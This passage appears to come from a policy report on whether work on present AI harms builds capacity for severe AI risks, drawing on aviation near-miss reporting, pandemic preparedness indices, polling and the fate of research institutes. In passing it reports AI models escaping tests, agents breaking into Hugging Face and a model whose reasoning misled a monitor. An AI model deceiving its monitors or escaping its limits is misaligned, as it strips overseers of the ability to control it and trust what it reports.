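Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and undercounting. They took each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and calculated

ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate

Adjusting for age changed the correlation between preparedness and excess deaths across 183 countries from 0.11 to −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths after the adjustment. Using the index's 2019 edition gave nearly the same result. But the excess deaths were estimates from one research institute, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers used figures from WHO or The Economist instead. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index.

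Other studies disagree even when they use similar data. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used the same institute's estimates for 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. *The Global Health Security Index* (Boyd, Baker and Wilson) analysed islands separately and used only the 2019 scores. It estimated that for a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher would mean about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. It found no link for islands, probably because many could keep the virus out by closing their borders.

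Wealth may explain much of the remaining pattern. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 59 countries, those with higher scores in the 2021 edition tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone.

Preparedness may also have protected ordinary health services. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, estimated that countries scoring at least 57 for preparedness avoided a fall of about 0.9 percentage points a year in childhood vaccination from 2020 to 2022. However, they found the cut-off of 57 by testing every whole number, and 19 of the 22 countries above it were rich.

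The index seems to have been useful largely as a measure of the general quality of government. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the death ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness and −0.03 with emergency response operations. The index's broad category for political and social conditions was also the only one that still predicted fewer deaths with the other mortality figures. Bollyky and colleagues similarly found that countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. The United States ranked first in the index but 41st of 57 high-income countries on the death ratio.

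The figure for emergency operations does not necessarily contradict Nigeria's experience, because the index relies on public information, which can show that a country has an emergency centre more easily than whether its staff can use it. COVID-19 was also much harder to trace than Ebola, because people could spread it without symptoms. The same caution applies to rankings of countries' readiness for frontier AI, such as the World Internet Conference's assessment. A country may score well for a published procedure that no one has tried, and wealthy countries may score well for reasons unrelated to AI.

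### Confidential near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had descended too early after misunderstanding a controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

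The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had reason to hesitate before confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
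2. Safety analysts read it and may contact the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes the reporter's identity and returns a slip that proves the date of filing.
4. NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it will normally waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years.

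NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected about two million reports, and its alerts have led to corrections of confusing charts, procedures and runway markings. Its effect on crashes is much harder to estimate. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one passenger, but airlines had also gained better engines, simulators, ground-proximity alarms and collision-avoidance systems. NASA warns that the number of reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

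Even good records don't prevent disasters if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were much closer. The FAA had this data before the crash but restricted the helicopter route only afterward.

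The OpenAI team that saw the first signs of trouble in May 2026 might have benefited from a confidential channel to an outside body that could not fine the company. NASA's reporting system protects the individual who reports, whereas most proposed safe harbours for AI protect the company. An engineer who disagreed with a decision to continue a test would need individual protection.

### Conditions that separate success from failure

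| Condition | Where people met it | Where they did not | AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent and rare harms share causes | Roof falls and deaths in mines, probably | Strains and deaths at General Motors | Likely for small and large cyberattacks, unlikely for biased triage and escapes |
| The same people and equipment are useful | Polio trackers and phones in Nigeria | Nigeria's Ebola isolation ward | True of misuse investigators and many monitors, less so of bias auditors |
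| Somebody can redirect them in time | Nigeria's Ebola centre, within three days | Washington's helicopter route | Companies can, but regulators often lack the legal power |
| A separate measure tracks the rare disaster | The oil industry's leak counts since 2010 | BP's reliance on injury rates | Companies publish few figures on internal testing |

Some of these conditions have stronger evidence than others. The mining study covers thousands of sites, while the evidence on redirecting staff comes mainly from individual cases that people studied because they went unusually well or badly. Meeting one condition also doesn't make up for missing another. The FAA had data on events with almost exactly the same cause as the 2025 collision, and the authority to change the route, but did not use them in time.

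### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Yorio and Moore could find out which incidents predicted deaths because their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. AI developers have no such record. Any warning signs they choose may also go out of date, because a new AI model can replace its predecessor within months and fail in different ways, while the causes of rock falls stay much the same from year to year.

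Investigators in older industries have to deal with people who conceal mistakes, but the hazard itself seldom conceals them. Refinery equipment can give a false reading, but it doesn't produce a persuasive explanation of why the reading is harmless. Claude Mythos 5 produced that kind of explanation when its reasoning misled a monitor.

Nigeria's emergency centre opened on the third day, which was soon enough because people with Ebola spread it only after they fall ill, and those they infect usually take several days to become infectious themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within hours, so a centre that opened on the third day would have been too late.

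Airlines also learned much of what they know about safety by investigating crashes, and after each crash the rest of the industry could still improve. After a lasting loss of human control over AI, people might have no opportunity to apply what they learned.

An AI developer with good records can recreate an incident hundreds of times, changing one safeguard at a time to see which would have stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic both did a limited version of this in 2026. Nobody could fly the TWA approach again with the same crew and the same misunderstanding. An AI company could therefore learn far more from a single near miss than an airline could, if the company has kept the records and somebody decides the event is worth investigating.

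## People, money and political support

Work on present-day AI harms and work on severe risks both need staff and money, and public agencies also need politicians and voters to tolerate what they investigate. Each kind of work could help the other get these or compete with it for them.

### The distraction charge

In June 2023, weeks after AI leaders signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, *Nature*'s editors asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that editorial to answer it. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, the charge is that a focus on unlikely disasters takes talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mainly on marginalised groups. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was particularly worried that this focus would divert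 money and legislators' time.

Interest in the risk of extinction from AI jumped in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and a series of public warnings, so that year is a rough test of whether such interest draws support away from work on present harms. Governments and funders don't seem to have abandoned present harms afterwards. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The best evidence of a shift away from present harms is Britain's AI Safety Summit that month, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to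 extinction. The organisers replied that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

Online attention followed a similar pattern. Google searches for algorithmic bias rose after that spring, and prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright. The model showed no clear effect for most other topics. It also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

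None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction debate. Comparisons with environmentalism have the same weakness. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades, while climate change has come to dominate environmental politics, but that share might have fallen faster if campaigners had cared less about the climate.

Experiments can get around this problem, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York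 Times*, so that the groups differed in subject but not in tone. All participants then rated what AI might do. The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats, corrected for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
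| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |

The drop of 0.42 fits the claim of distraction, but it did not appear when the study was repeated with more participants. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

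That is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and it shows very little about institutions. A survey respondent can worry more about every risk at once, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

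### Whether present harms crowd out severe risks

The opposite effect matters more for the claim about capacity. If work on present-day harms took staff and money from preparation for severe risks, that loss could cancel any capacity that carried over. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested it for public opinion, since one of their groups read only about immediate harms. The main text of their article doesn't report whether that group became less worried about extinction, but their data are public, so somebody could check.

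*Brainrot* (2026) suggests how crowding out might work inside companies and universities. Firms prioritize harms the law already covers, such as discrimination, because violations can lead to fines or loss of market access. Tangible problems also attract effort because progress on them is easier to show. But the paper tries to explain the neglect of addiction and lost skills, not of dangerous models, and it leaves its explanation for others to test.

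Journalists lean towards tangible harms too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation was more prominent in news coverage of AI than in the research literature. Experts' worries are more evenly spread. When the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each picked three top concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 22.1% included disinformation. These findings don't show whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

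### Who works with whom

If the same people could work on both present-day harms and later risks, institutions could move them more easily when a new danger appeared. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, which suggests that few researchers work across the two fields. They started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

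Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the two fields is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the usual structure of research, in which a few prolific people write with many others. Another of their measures is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, a real but modest gap. About half of the authors on the map had also used terms from both fields in their papers.

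Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers study instead of whom they know. They found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work on how to explain a model's decisions, unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data and malicious use. Only 32 papers mainly attacked the other field. Few papers seriously combined the two fields. Of those, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with one of the 21 from ethics. The low ethics count is odd because auditing is a speciality of that field. Ethics researchers may write about audits without mentioning severe risks, in which case the fields share more useful methods than the count suggests.

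Co-authorship shows who has worked together on a paper, but not who reads whose work, who changes jobs or who shares an office. Many of the people whose skills matter most here, such as fraud investigators, on-call engineers and a privacy regulator's lawyers, rarely publish at AI conferences. A map of co-authors could leave out Anthropic's misuse investigators entirely, for example.

If different people do the two kinds of work, skills will spread slowly between the two fields, but the fields will also seldom compete for the same staff. They may compete earlier, when students choose a subject or funders choose a programme. Neither study followed careers or budgets, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding as an open question.

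### What moves the public

Work on present-day AI harms and work on later risks could help each other politically even if the researchers never meet. The usual argument is that people will support AI regulation because of harms they can picture, and that the resulting laws and agencies will then be available to deal with worse dangers.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and finished last or second to last in most demographic groups.

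Messages about near harms did not consistently do better than those about distant ones. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health. The test did not cover medical bias, privacy or disinformation. Inequality is probably the closest theme to biased triage, and it was unpopular. A campaign built on the themes that most moved the public would therefore focus on jobs and children, and might build few of the capacities discussed so far.

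Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have reason to want public mobilisation, but also to find out what works. They measured which messages people picked, not whether anyone then wrote to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue. Google searches are better evidence of behaviour. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and news outlets widely reported suicides linked to chatbots.

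Public opinion may have shifted since AI agents broke out of tests in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

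Earlier figures on public concern about loss of control are harder to interpret because they conflict. A forum essay, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, based on a survey by the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, cite its survey as one of several in which concern held steady at about 60%. The questions may have differed. The new polls still make it hard to argue that the public can't take severe risks seriously, though being concerned is much easier than campaigning.

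### Institutions that lost support

Public concern about a problem doesn't protect every institution that works on it. The Stanford Internet Observatory spent five years studying the abuse of online platforms, including false claims about elections, and House Republicans accused it of helping to censor conservatives. Two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees, according to a Washington Post report quoted in NYU Stern's *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that founding director Alex Stamos had left the eight-person team, the university had not renewed research director Renée DiResta's contract, and others had to look for new jobs.

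Stanford denied that it had shut down its Internet Observatory. Its *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)* lists what would continue, including a journal, a research conference and a group that shares teaching materials. The Washington Post's *Stanford’s top disinformation research group collapses under pressure* reported that the three remaining staff would either leave or move to the university's Cyber Policy Center. Both accounts can be true, because a journal can continue after the team that founded it has left.

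Most of the skills moved elsewhere. DiResta went to Georgetown University. Stamos, who came from the cybersecurity industry, had already joined a company in it and kept lecturing at Stanford. The Observatory's partners at the University of Washington went on studying election rumours. But a team that could begin work on a new campaign within hours had broken up, and its former members can't easily re-create it.

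The US government made larger cuts. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda with about 120 staff, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse. The department moved some of the work to a smaller office, which it closed in April 2025. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. There seems to be no public account of where most of these people went.

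CISA's contested work was vulnerable, but it kept its main job, cybersecurity. In October 2026 it used that expertise to help write the federal guidance on AI agents that escape their limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken on some of the work of finding influence operations, using Nimmo's scale. The method has lasted, but either company can end the work at any time, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

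### A British institute drops bias

Britain kept its AI Safety Institute but changed its remit. When the government founded the institute in 2023, its declared subject ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote in a letter published by the UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others in government were handling. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported.

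The government kept the present-day harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but dropped those that people argue about. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the letter named fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

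It is less clear how much capacity the change destroyed. Kyle said in a written statement to the UK Parliament that the institute had always had these priorities. If so, it may have had few bias specialists to lose. Some work on contested subjects continued. Researchers at the institute led Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, which appeared five months after the name change. A method for measuring how far a chatbot can change people's minds is useful to a security institute too.

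### Allies and partisan disputes

These cases support two opposite strategies. The argument for a broad agenda is that it brings in more people and makes it harder for companies to evade regulation. *What Is AI Safety?* warns that if safety means only preventing catastrophe, governments may leave experts on present harms out of their deliberations, and developers may talk about safety while resisting effective rules. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce severe risks. People could then support the same law for different reasons, as Stix and Maas proposed.

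But public demand may produce a law that addresses only present-day harms. In autumn 2025 California enacted SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and a separate law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Public anger about suicides probably helped pass the chatbot law, but that law gives officials no new way to learn that a model has escaped from a test.

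The argument for a narrow agenda is that opposition to one part of an institution's work can damage the rest. The Stanford Internet Observatory also investigated child sexual abuse material, work that few people oppose, but it lost most of its staff because of attacks on its election research. A national institute that tested models for both political bias and help with biological weapons could lose its budget because of opposition to the political bias tests.

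Working only on severe risks may not keep an agency out of politics either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023, but if the gap keeps widening, an agency that deals only with severe risks could become a partisan target.

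An agency could get some of the benefits of both strategies by starting with fraud, hacking and the sexual abuse of children. These harms have victims today and almost no political defenders. Working on hacking also gives staff more relevant practice for severe risks than working on biased triage or disinformation. However, patients whom a biased tool ranks too low would have to rely on another institution, which might be easier to cut.
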